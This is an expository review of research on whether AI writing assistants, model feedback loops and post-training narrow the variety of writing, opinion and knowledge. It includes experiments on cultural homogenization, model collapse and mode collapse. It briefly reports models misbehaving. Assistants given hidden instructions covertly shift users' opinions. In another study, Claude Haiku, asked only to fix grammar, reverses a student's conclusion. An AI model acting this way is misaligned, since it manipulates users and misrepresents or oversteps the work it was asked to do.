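which is 0 at the Indian average and 1 at the American one. If assisted Indian essays have an average position of 0.4 and assisted American essays 0.9, the gap between the groups has halved, from 1 to 0.5. The Indians made four fifths of the movement, which a diversity index would not reveal.

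### Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether an American assistant makes Indians write more like Americans. The participants were 60 Indians and 58 Americans, recruited online, who had always lived in their own country. Everyone wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. While writing, 65 randomly chosen participants (36 Indians and 29 Americans) saw autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key. In this group, AI text made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one.

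| Writers compared | Increase in similarity, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Two Indians, both with AI | 0.26 |
| Two Americans, both with AI | 0.33 |
| An Indian and an American, both with AI | 0.44 |
| An Indian with AI and an American without | 0.22 |
| An Indian without AI and an American with | 0.12 |

Each increase is relative to pairs of the same nationalities writing without AI. Essays became more alike within both groups, but the average cosine similarity between the groups rose most, from 0.48 to 0.54. The last two rows show that AI brought Indians' essays closer to Americans' unassisted writing than it brought Americans' essays to Indians' unassisted writing, which suggests that the groups converged mainly on the American style.

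The test of direction is suggestive at best. The Indian participants accepted more AI text, so they would have moved further even if GPT-4o's style lay halfway between the two cultures. If people move in proportion to the AI text they accept, that difference alone would have moved the Indians 1.26 times as far as the Americans. The ratio of the two effects is about 1.8, so heavier reliance on AI may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. Agarwal and colleagues don't test whether the two effects differ by more than chance. They also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although the 2,784 pairs of unassisted Indian and American essays came from only 53 people.

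Their vocabulary results show more clearly that the Indians moved toward the Americans. Without AI, the Indians repeated words more than the Americans did. With AI, the Indians' vocabulary became as varied as the Americans', which didn't change. The difference between the cultures disappeared, even though each Indian text became more varied.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a program to guess a writer's nationality. It was right for 90.6% of the essays written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. Sourati and colleagues had trained their programs only on unedited texts, so a uniform change of style could have confused them. Agarwal's program learned from assisted essays too, so its drop in accuracy is better evidence that the differences between the groups had shrunk. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with 55% for always guessing "Indian". An email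 about leave need not mention any food or festival, so the assistant must have changed something subtler. AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups, so better grammar doesn't explain the drop.

The essays about Diwali and biryani show how cultural detail can get lost when people write with AI. One Indian who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family and lighting the house with earthen lamps. An AI-assisted essay about Diwali mentioned lights, sweets, family gatherings and "joyous celebrations". An unassisted essay on biryani explained the Malabar recipe, with its nutmeg, and listed raita, lemon pickle and date chutney as accompaniments, while an assisted one praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations and do not report how many details were lost. The assisted essays kept some local detail,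 including oil lamps, fireworks and the Hyderabadi style of biryani.

The assistant always suggested pizza or sushi first for a favourite food, and Christmas first for a festival. No Indian participant chose sushi without AI, and three did with it. Of the essays about celebrities, 13 of the 24 unassisted ones and 16 of the 36 assisted ones were about Indian public figures, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

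### Japanese and American emails

English is a second language for most Indians, so Agarwal's participants may have welcomed help with the language as well as the content. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write in their own languages. Each wrote three emails to a supervisor: one without AI, one with a direct AI draft, and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies, per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese employees used more of these markers than the Americans.

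| Change in markers per 100 words | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese writers | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American writers | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups changed most when the draft clashed with their own habits, which is close to what copying alone would produce. On average, 87–95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the emails had roughly the draft's style whoever sent them, and writers whose usual style differed more from the draft's changed more.

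Either draft moves the two groups towards a common style, but the direct draft mostly changes the Japanese group's style and the indirect draft mostly changes the Americans'. If each group had received only the draft that suited it, the gap between them would have grown slightly, by about 0.8 markers. The same tool can therefore erase or preserve a cultural difference, depending on whether it adapts to the user.

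Individual writers may also have become more alike. After adjustment for nationality and type of draft, the change from a person's unaided email to their assisted ones was 0.93 markers lower for each additional politeness marker in the unaided email. Taken literally, this means only 7% of the original difference between two writers remained in their assisted emails. But people are more polite in some emails than in others, so part of the difference would have disappeared even without AI. We can't tell how much, because each participant wrote only one unaided email.

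The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary use. Sakai and colleagues picked the pairs of drafts that differed most in style, gave everyone in a condition the same draft, and excluded anyone who didn't request a draft both times, including 36% of the Americans. All three models that wrote the drafts were more indirect when prompted in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese employee would normally start from a more suitable draft. Because the researchers chose the styles, their results can't confirm that today's models push people towards American norms.

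Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, repeated parts of Agarwal's experiment with 149 Indians and Americans, and the Indians again relied more on the assistant than the Americans did. Some participants saw a chart of the AI's values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. Seeing the chart reduced the share of AI text in their essays by an average of 20%. Participants who saw only the AI's values also wrote more distinctive texts, but those who saw them next to their own values did not.

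### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People with the favourable assistant argued that social media is good about twice as often as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction.

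How such shifts affect variety depends on which assistants people use. If everyone used the favourable one, the spread might not change. If half the public used each assistant, the assistants' opposite leanings would move the two halves apart and add about 4% to the variance of opinions (0.2²). In the posts, where the shift was half a standard deviation, the variance would rise by 25%.

A successor by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026 and had 2,582 participants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In one, people who wrote about standardized testing in schools with an assistant that favoured it ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than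 people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the other experiment, the researchers recorded opinions on topics such as the death penalty and fracking weeks in advance, and again found a shift towards the assistant's side.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about the bias didn't reduce the shift in what they believed. This doesn't contradict the success of Gao's chart, because Gao and colleagues measured how much AI text people used. A warned writer may copy less AI text and still be persuaded by it.

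Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that AI can homogenize thoughts as well as words. The half-point shift could have happened with or without a loss of variety in opinions. Suppose unaided writers average 3 on the five-point scale and the assistant argues for 5. If everyone moves up by half a point, the variance stays the same. If everyone moves a quarter of the way from their own opinion to 5, the average also rises by half a point, but the variance falls by 44%. The experiment that recorded earlier opinions could show which of these is closer to the truth. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those furthest from its position may also be the most resistant.

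Nobody knows how long the changes last, since both studies measured opinions only shortly after the writing task. Both also used deliberately biased assistants. In the earlier study, 86% of GPT-3's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. The experiments therefore show that a biased assistant can shift users' opinions, but an ordinary one may have a much smaller effect.

### Essays that stop taking sides

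Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested an assistant without such instructions. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 let it write a large part of the essay. Another model classified the essays, and the share it labeled neutral was 69% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI.

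A move to the middle would narrow the range of written opinion, since essays on both sides would become more neutral. But the participants chose how much to use the assistant, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. An essay can also be more neutral than the person who wrote it, and the heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice.

Editing by a language model can also change a writer's conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, and the revisions tended to be more supportive of the cars. When asked only to correct the grammar of one essay, Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed the student's claim that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks into a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

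The researchers also studied actual peer reviews from a leading AI conference in 2026. For about 9,000 submissions, they compared a review by a person with one that a detection program attributed to AI. The AI reviews gave scores a point higher on average. They focused less on clarity and relevance and more on whether others could reproduce the work. Both reviews in each pair were of the same submission, so differences in quality can't explain this shift in standards. Even with this shift, reviewers' scores could still vary as much as before.

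### What models answer in opinion surveys

Researchers have compared models' opinions with people's since at least 2023, when Santurkar and colleagues used questions from American polls and Durmus and colleagues added other countries. Both teams found that models represent some groups better than others, according to *Speak vs. Know* (2026). Another popular way to compare them is to place models on a map of the world's values, with one axis from traditional to secular and another from "survival", or economic security, to "self-expression", or personal freedom. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes an article in *The Economist* that tested 25 recent models this way. A model's place on such a map shows which way its opinions lean, but a single point doesn't show how much they vary.

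In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and compared the answers with those of 5,171 adults. The models' answers were bleaker than people's, with scores below the human average on all four scales, and they differed less from one another than people's do.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares people's and models' answers about what to do in specific situations, which makes it more relevant to users who ask for advice. It reports that where people were evenly divided, many models recommended the same action almost every time, and that combining different models did not restore the variety. Models may also cluster politically. A Swedish study placed five of six models in the political centre and found that the sixth deviated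 strongly, according to Karlgren (2026) in *Forskare*. On religion, Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes three studies in which chatbots tended to leave out religious perspectives and steered people who asked about conversion towards some faiths and away from others.

But models from different countries don't all agree. In a second questionnaire by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, only two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, endorsed collectivism. Language may matter more than a model's country of origin. Han and Liu asked four models 260 questions from the World Values Survey in English and in two forms of written Chinese, and the answers clustered by language more than by model. If people mostly use assistants in their own language, opinions could narrow within each country while the differences between countries remain. This would not protect people who use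 English as a second language, to whom models already tend to give the English-language account of local history.

Researchers also ask models to simulate whole populations by describing a different person in each prompt. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) simulated people from Chile and other countries, and in the main comparisons the variance of their preferences was only 0.4–10.5% of the variance among real people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that 97–100% of the Americans simulated by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the same answer to each of three of the five Pew survey questions.

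Variety within demographic groups and variety between them can change separately, so two other findings that seem to conflict can both be true. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, says that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, while *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) finds that groups which differ in reality often get very similar answers. A model that gives all young men one answer and all older women another shows no variety within either group but may exaggerate the difference between them. If it gives everyone the same answer to a question, there is no variety within groups or between them.

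These simulations test how well a model imitates the variety of people's opinions. They are a warning to pollsters who want to replace respondents with software, but a model can simulate Chileans inaccurately without changing what real Chileans think.

### More views for each person

Assistants can also introduce people to views they would not otherwise encounter. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that models can simulate a wider range of perspectives than any one person has, though perhaps not as wide a range as a real group has. People may also consider opposing views when an assistant presents them. In Jakesch's experiment, only 15% of the people whose opinion the assistant contradicted said it lacked knowledge or expertise. When Ashkinaze and colleagues showed people many ideas from ChatGPT, the group's own ideas became more varied.

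Public debate may not widen even when each person encounters more arguments. Suppose a hundred voters each know three arguments about a referendum, and together they know thirty. An assistant then tells all of them the same eight. Every voter now knows more arguments, and the public still knows all thirty. But if people mostly repeat what they read last, the debate will concentrate on those eight. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to record both the arguments people know and the ones they use. *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* instead tests whether chatbots can combine conflicting values. That ability would help, but the test does not measure what users learn.

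### Opinion across a whole population

None of these studies has measured a fall in the variety of opinion across a real population. The retracted study of conservatives and liberals on Reddit came close, but it measured the similarity of comments, which may be high even when people disagree.

A direct test would use a survey that has asked the same questions for decades, such as the World Values Survey. Researchers would calculate the variance and the effective number of answers to each question, and check whether either fell faster after 2022 than before. They would also compare people who use assistants heavily with similar people who don't, and they would need to report the average answer to see whose view was gaining. Even a clear fall in diversity would not prove that opinions had become locked in, because people might diverge again.

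Such a test needs large samples. With a thousand randomly chosen people in each of two surveys, researchers could reliably detect a change in variance only if it were at least about 11–18%, depending on how the answers are distributed. To detect a 4% change, the effect calculated above for two rival assistants, they would need 8,000 to 20,000 people per survey, or many questions on which opinion moved in the same way.

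## Feedback between models, their users and later models

People publish text they write with language models, developers train new models on that text, and people then write with the new models. A small loss of variety at each step could therefore add up to a large one. Several mathematical models of this loop differ on whether it narrows writing and knowledge without limit, mainly because they use different assumptions about where new variety comes from.

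### How rare kinds disappear

Suppose 1% of all essays about trees mention the baobab, and a developer trains a model on 100 of them chosen at random. The chance that none of the 100 mentions it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none does, a model that learns only from those essays will never mention the baobab, and neither will a second model trained on the first one's output, unless somebody adds new text that mentions it.

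*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealized version of this process, in which each model exactly reproduces the share of each kind of output in its training sample, and the next model trains only on what that model produces. One kind eventually replaces all the others. Each kind's chance of surviving equals its original share, so the baobab, which starts at 1%, has a 99% chance of dying out.

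Some diversity measures would miss the early losses. If half the essays are about oaks and 1% are about each of fifty other trees, a sample of 100 essays will on average include none about 18 of the rare trees. Order-0 diversity falls from 51 to about 33, while order-2 diversity falls only from 3.9 to 3.8. Mean pairwise cosine, which corresponds to order 2, would hardly change.

Real training sets are so large that random sampling is likely to miss only extremely rare material. But Shumailov and colleagues describe two other sources of error, which more data may not fix. A model can be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure can be imperfect. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, add that a low temperature removes rare text from a model's output before the next model is trained on it.

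### Keeping human text in the mix

Shumailov and colleagues also tested the process on OPT-125m, a very small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it continue each passage, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models generated text with beam search, which favours probable sentences, so rare text probably disappeared faster than it would have with ordinary sampling. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

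Human text helps because it can bring back what was lost. In the baobab example, if ten of every hundred essays are newly written by people, a lost baobab returns after about ten rounds on average. The developer can instead keep all the old essays and add a hundred machine-written ones each round. Every kind in the first sample then survives, and each new batch is a smaller share of the total. The Gini-Simpson index falls by only about 0.6% on average, even after infinitely many rounds, whereas it falls to zero if each batch replaces the one before.

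Accumulating data protects less well against a biased model. If each model mentions baobabs half as often as its training data does, their share falls from 1% to 0.35% after nine additions. That is still far more than the 0.002% that would remain if each batch replaced the last.

Researchers disagree about how much human text is needed to prevent model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small fixed shares of human text are not enough and that more is needed than earlier work implied. Xie and Hu cite findings that even a little synthetic data can do damage. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes theories in which a high enough share of real data keeps training stable, and another in which collapse persists in any mixture of real and synthetic data. Some of this disagreement may come from different definitions of collapse, since a model can be permanently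 worse than one trained on human text without ever converging on a single answer.

The remedies also require information that developers may lack. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), the remedies assume that a developer controls the loop, knows which model wrote the text or has labels for it. Even a perfect AI detector would miss ideas that came from a model but were written up by a person. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article by hand using its list.

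Many assistants now search the web and read pages before they answer, so AI-written pages can influence their answers without retraining. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reports simulations in which assistants that relied on AI-written pages became increasingly likely to give the same recommendations. The simulations come from Graphite, a company that sells advice on visibility in AI search.

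### When people stop looking for rare knowledge

Unlike a model in training, people can choose their sources. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people each choose to draw a sample from the whole curve, draw a cheaper AI sample that never comes from the tails, or do nothing. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the latest 100 samples. People earn a reward for moving it closer to the truth, and they use past rewards to judge which source is worth its price.

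These rewards work against collapse. As more people rely on AI, public knowledge of the tails shrinks, so a sample from the tails earns more. Whether people return to sampling the tails depends on the price difference and on how quickly they notice the higher rewards.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations the gap is 0.09 if AI costs the same as the other source, 0.22 if it is 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it is 50% cheaper. (Peterson describes the last gap as 3.2 times the first, but by these figures it is more than four times.) The loss keeps growing because each generation treats existing public knowledge as the full range of what there is to know, and the AI then cuts off the tails of that narrower range. Without generations, the tails thin out but the loss doesn't keep growing. The gap also stays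 small if people learn quickly or if the AI omits only the most extreme knowledge.

The simulation's default AI is unrealistically narrow. It omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is over 40% of the true distribution, and users cannot get the rest from it. Real models also skip rare items. Peterson asked two models 100 times each to list twenty languages, and they named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although about as many people use sign languages as speak Italian. But Kirsten and colleagues got many more valid answers from models just by asking for ones they had not yet given.

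Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* concerns the amount of shared knowledge rather than its variety. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge. AI advice can replace that effort, so decisions may improve now while shared knowledge shrinks. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this result depends on how strongly people reduce their effort, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar did not measure, and on the doubtful assumption that AI can't create general knowledge.

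People can also break a feedback loop by checking what they copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people learn from an AI that tracks their own average. In these simulations, easy copying leaves the population no better off (Rogers' paradox) unless people relearn for themselves when a copied answer fails.

### Writers who adapt to a model

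Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model style instead of knowledge. They describe a style by the shares of its features, such as the share of sentences that are short. Each writer has a preferred style r that never changes, and gradually moves towards a compromise with the assistant's style q:

target = (1 − λ)r + λq

Here λ is the writer's conformity, from 0 to 1. The assistant can be a fixed model that everyone shares, a shared model that developers keep retraining on users' average style, or a personalized model. A personalized model gets a fraction ρ of its new training signal from its own user and the rest from all users.

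Suppose Ann prefers 40% short sentences and Ben prefers 80%, while the model starts at 30%. With λ = 1/2 and ρ = 2/3, the formulas give these long-run styles:

| Assistant | Assistant's style | Ann | Ben | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Fixed, shared | 30% | 35% | 55% | 20 points |
| Retrained, shared | 60% | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Personalized | 50% for Ann, 70% for Ben | 45% | 75% | 30 points |

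Retraining on users' text brings Ann and Ben as close together as the fixed model does, but it replaces the developer's norm with the users' own average. Thejaswi and colleagues prove this for any number of writers who conform equally. Either shared model multiplies the difference between two writers by 1 − λ, while personalization multiplies it by (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ), which is larger whenever ρ and λ are above zero. If some writers conform more than others, retraining can reduce variety further, as it did in the simulations.

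This reassuring result depends on fixed preferences. If Ann and Ben came to prefer whatever style they had last settled into, each such cycle with a shared model would halve the difference between them until almost none was left. In the equations, every share also carries over exactly, so no rare feature can disappear by chance the way the baobab did.

Writers may also conform more than is good for them as a group. In a second model, each writer benefits from matching the norm, dislikes departing from their own style, and enjoys standing out from others. If these motives have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and writers' quirks are unrelated, each writer does best with λ = 1/2. The group would do best with λ = 1/3, because a writer who conforms makes everyone else stand out less. The variance between writers would be 1.78 times as large at λ = 1/3 as at λ = 1/2. If nobody values standing out, conformity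 is harmless because each writer's best choice is also best for the group.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that feedback could fix a population on a false belief. In its model, people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity and tell an AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their overconfident beliefs.

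Let a be the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and b the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as their own. If the number of people times a times b is greater than 1, the population becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. With a personalized assistant that has one user, a times b must exceed 1 for the same false certainty to develop, so at least one of them has to give the other's belief more weight than its own.

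In a simulation by Qiu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano played 100 people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. These simulated people consulted an authority that summarized their opinions. On all four topics, they ended up near one extreme. They received no outside evidence, and real people may not defer to an authority the way a language model does when instructed to.

The test on real users used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that people had with OpenAI's models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured variety by how far apart two random concepts were in the tree. For moral, political and religious concepts, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend bent downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version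 of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to lower variety after updates, but only two of the effects were statistically significant, and the main effect was not one of them (p = 0.07).

Even a clear drop after an update would not prove a feedback loop, because people may start using a version with new abilities for different tasks. To show feedback, researchers would need evidence that a version narrowed its users' ideas because it had learned from earlier users, such as a comparison with a version trained without those users' text. Messages also show what people ask about, which may differ from what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occur.

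### Pictures passed back and forth

Feedback loops can also run without people. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a text and a second model describe the picture, then passed the description back to the first model to draw, for 100 rounds. They ran 700 of these chains from 100 very different prompts at seven temperatures. One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, passed through a library and ended in a luxurious red room. The final descriptions fell into about 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. The chains converged even at higher temperatures, and so did chains using other combinations of models.

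The figure of 12 groups is only a rough summary. When Hintze and colleagues analysed each temperature separately, the same method usually found 15 to 20 groups, more than in the pooled data. The chains may also not stay on one motif. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, some suddenly switched to another generic motif, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*.

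A likely reason for the convergence is that a short description leaves out most of a picture, and the drawing model fills the gaps with whatever was common in its training data. Model collapse can't explain it, because nobody retrained these models. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that consecutive images in a similar loop were already much alike by the second round.

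Hintze and colleagues compare their result to experiments in which people retell a story from memory, one after another, and the story drifts towards what they find familiar. Safir, Blackwell and Debnath (2026), in *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*, call this comparison short-sighted because the training images come disproportionately from Western sources. When they tried to recreate works by the Bangladeshi painter SM Sultan with OpenAI's DALL-E 3, it misrepresented everyday clothes and objects even when the prompts were long and detailed. The two explanations are compatible, since a chain can drift towards the familiar while the training data determine what counts as familiar. Having a chain of people describe and redraw the same pictures would show whether models lose more variety than people do.

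### The "vicious cycle" in the headlines

*AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026), published on October 2, 2026, said in its headline that research showed a "vicious cycle" could cause global knowledge collapse. A Ukrainian report from the same day, 24 Канал's *Штучний інтелект звужує кругозір людства і загрожує глобальним колапсом знань* (2026), gave the same warning and named a Copenhagen study of 27 models. The source is therefore almost certainly Wright and colleagues' comparison of models' claims with Google results, which the University of Copenhagen described in *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026).

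That study measured models' answers but did not test what people learned from them or train new models on them, so it did not observe a cycle. Newer models mostly made more varied claims than older ones, the opposite of what such a cycle would be expected to produce. By the study's effective numbers, Google search gives 18.7% more varied information than GPT-5. That makes GPT-5 about 15.7% less varied than search, not at least 18.7% less, as the university's press release says.

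### Which steps researchers have observed

| Step in the loop | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Models' answers vary less than people's | observed in several tasks |
| People take over what models suggest | observed in experiments, mostly lasting minutes |
| AI text enters the web | observed |
| Training on model output removes rare material | observed in small models with little or no human text |
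| Widely used models lose variety because of AI text on the web | not observed |
| People's own preferences drift towards the model's style | only modeled |
| People stop seeking rare knowledge because AI is cheaper | only modeled |

The strength of the effects is also uncertain. In Sakai and colleagues' email experiment, 7% of the differences between writers remained. Taken literally, that would put λ at 0.93, but ordinary use probably has a weaker effect.

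A developer could test whether AI text on the web makes later models' output less varied. It would train one base model on web pages from before ChatGPT and another on the same amount of newer text, matched by topic, and then compare the variety of their continuations. Testing base models would keep the effects of post-training out of the result.

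## Where training removes variety

Base models give much more varied answers than the assistants that developers build from them. A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see which stages reduce variety.

Parikh gave four such copies of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, the census's one-word prompts. Each copy answered all 96 prompts 20 times.

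| Copy taken after | Surprisal against the 105 census models (bits) | Answers matching their favourite | Entropy of its own answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.88 | 23% | 3.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.44 | 54% | 1.35 |
| Preference optimization | 2.18 | 58% | 1.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 57% | 1.09 |

The order-1 effective number of answers is 2 raised to the power of the entropy. In a typical category, it fell from about 9 to 2.5 at supervised fine-tuning, and the two later stages lowered it only to 2.1. Supervised fine-tuning also made the largest change in the two smaller models that Parikh traced, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. In Tülu, the later stages moved the answers slightly away from those of other models.

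Part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer the question. A base model may continue "Name a tree" with another line of a quiz, which makes its output look varied. Parikh therefore also measured the probability each copy gave to the census models' top answers, about six per category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. OLMo 3.1 32B ranked it first in 68% of categories both before and after fine-tuning, but the favourite's share of the probability rose from 44% to 58%. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a preference the base model already had, though by less than the sampled answers suggest.

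### Why rewards can favour a single peak

In reinforcement learning, each answer y earns a reward R(y), and many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average of ln(p/p₀) over the new model's answers, where p is an answer's new probability and p₀ is its starting probability. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

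GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what perfect training would produce. Writing the objective as one sum gives

Σ p(y) [R(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y))] = −β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / (p₀(y) e^(R(y)/β))]

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is −β times the KL divergence between p and a distribution proportional to p₀(y) e^(R(y)/β). It is largest when the two are identical, so that distribution is the best possible model. For any two answers A and B, it follows that

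p(A)/p(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × e^((R(A) − R(B))/β)

Suppose a model initially gives answer A 12% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, both of them right, and spreads the other 78% over many wrong answers. If A and B earn equal rewards, the ratio between them stays at 1.2 for any value of the penalty weight β, and A makes up 55% of the right answers. The penalty preserves the variety in this case, but it would also preserve a ratio of 50 to 1, so a right answer that starts out much rarer than another remains so after training.

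Now suppose that A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, perhaps because human raters slightly preferred A. With β at 0.1, A makes up 77% of the right answers, and with β at 0.01, more than 99.99%. At 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the odds in favour of A grow by a factor of about 10⁴³. Direct preference optimization, a common method for the preference stage, optimizes toward a solution of the same form, so it can also make a model almost always give an answer that raters only slightly preferred.

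Actual training can remove more variety than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for a random choice of 1 or 2 and rewarded both numbers equally. After ordinary training with a range of penalties, the model gave only one number in all but one run, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured. Perfect training would have kept both numbers unless the starting model almost never said 2.

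*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) offers an explanation, using an idealized model without a penalty in which each answer has its own adjustable score. Every mixture of right answers then earns the same reward. But the model produces the likelier answer more often, so training reinforces it more often, and an answer with even a slight lead eventually replaces the others. In the simplest version, an answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability times the share of answers that are still wrong. Applied to A and B, this rule gives:

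| Right answers | Ratio of A to B | Effective number of right answers (order 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (start) | 1.2 | 1.98 |
| 54% | 2 | 1.80 |
| 88% | 10 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.02 |

Most of the variety disappears after the model has become right more often than wrong.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of variety to the pursuit of average reward, and describes the penalty as a way to counteract it that developers must tune carefully. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason a weak penalty may fail. The ideal result would be the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. Training then moves the network towards a distribution it can represent, such as one that repeats a few safe answers.

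### Three paths from one base model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 along three paths. The Think path produces a reasoning model and uses example answers from only two older models. The Instruct path produces a model that answers directly and uses examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero path applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

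The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. They measured the variety of word sequences, the average distance between embeddings, how far answers contradicted one another, and the Vendi Score. The table gives the average embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's.

| Path | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
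|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The 62% is the fall in average distance over the whole Think path, from 0.32 to 0.12, not a fall in an effective number. For 16 answers, that corresponds to a drop in the order-2 effective number from 1.43 to 1.13, or about a fifth. The Vendi Score, which gives less weight to weak similarities, fell by almost half, from about 3.4 to 1.8. All three figures describe a real narrowing, but "62% of diversity lost" suggests that three in five ideas vanished.

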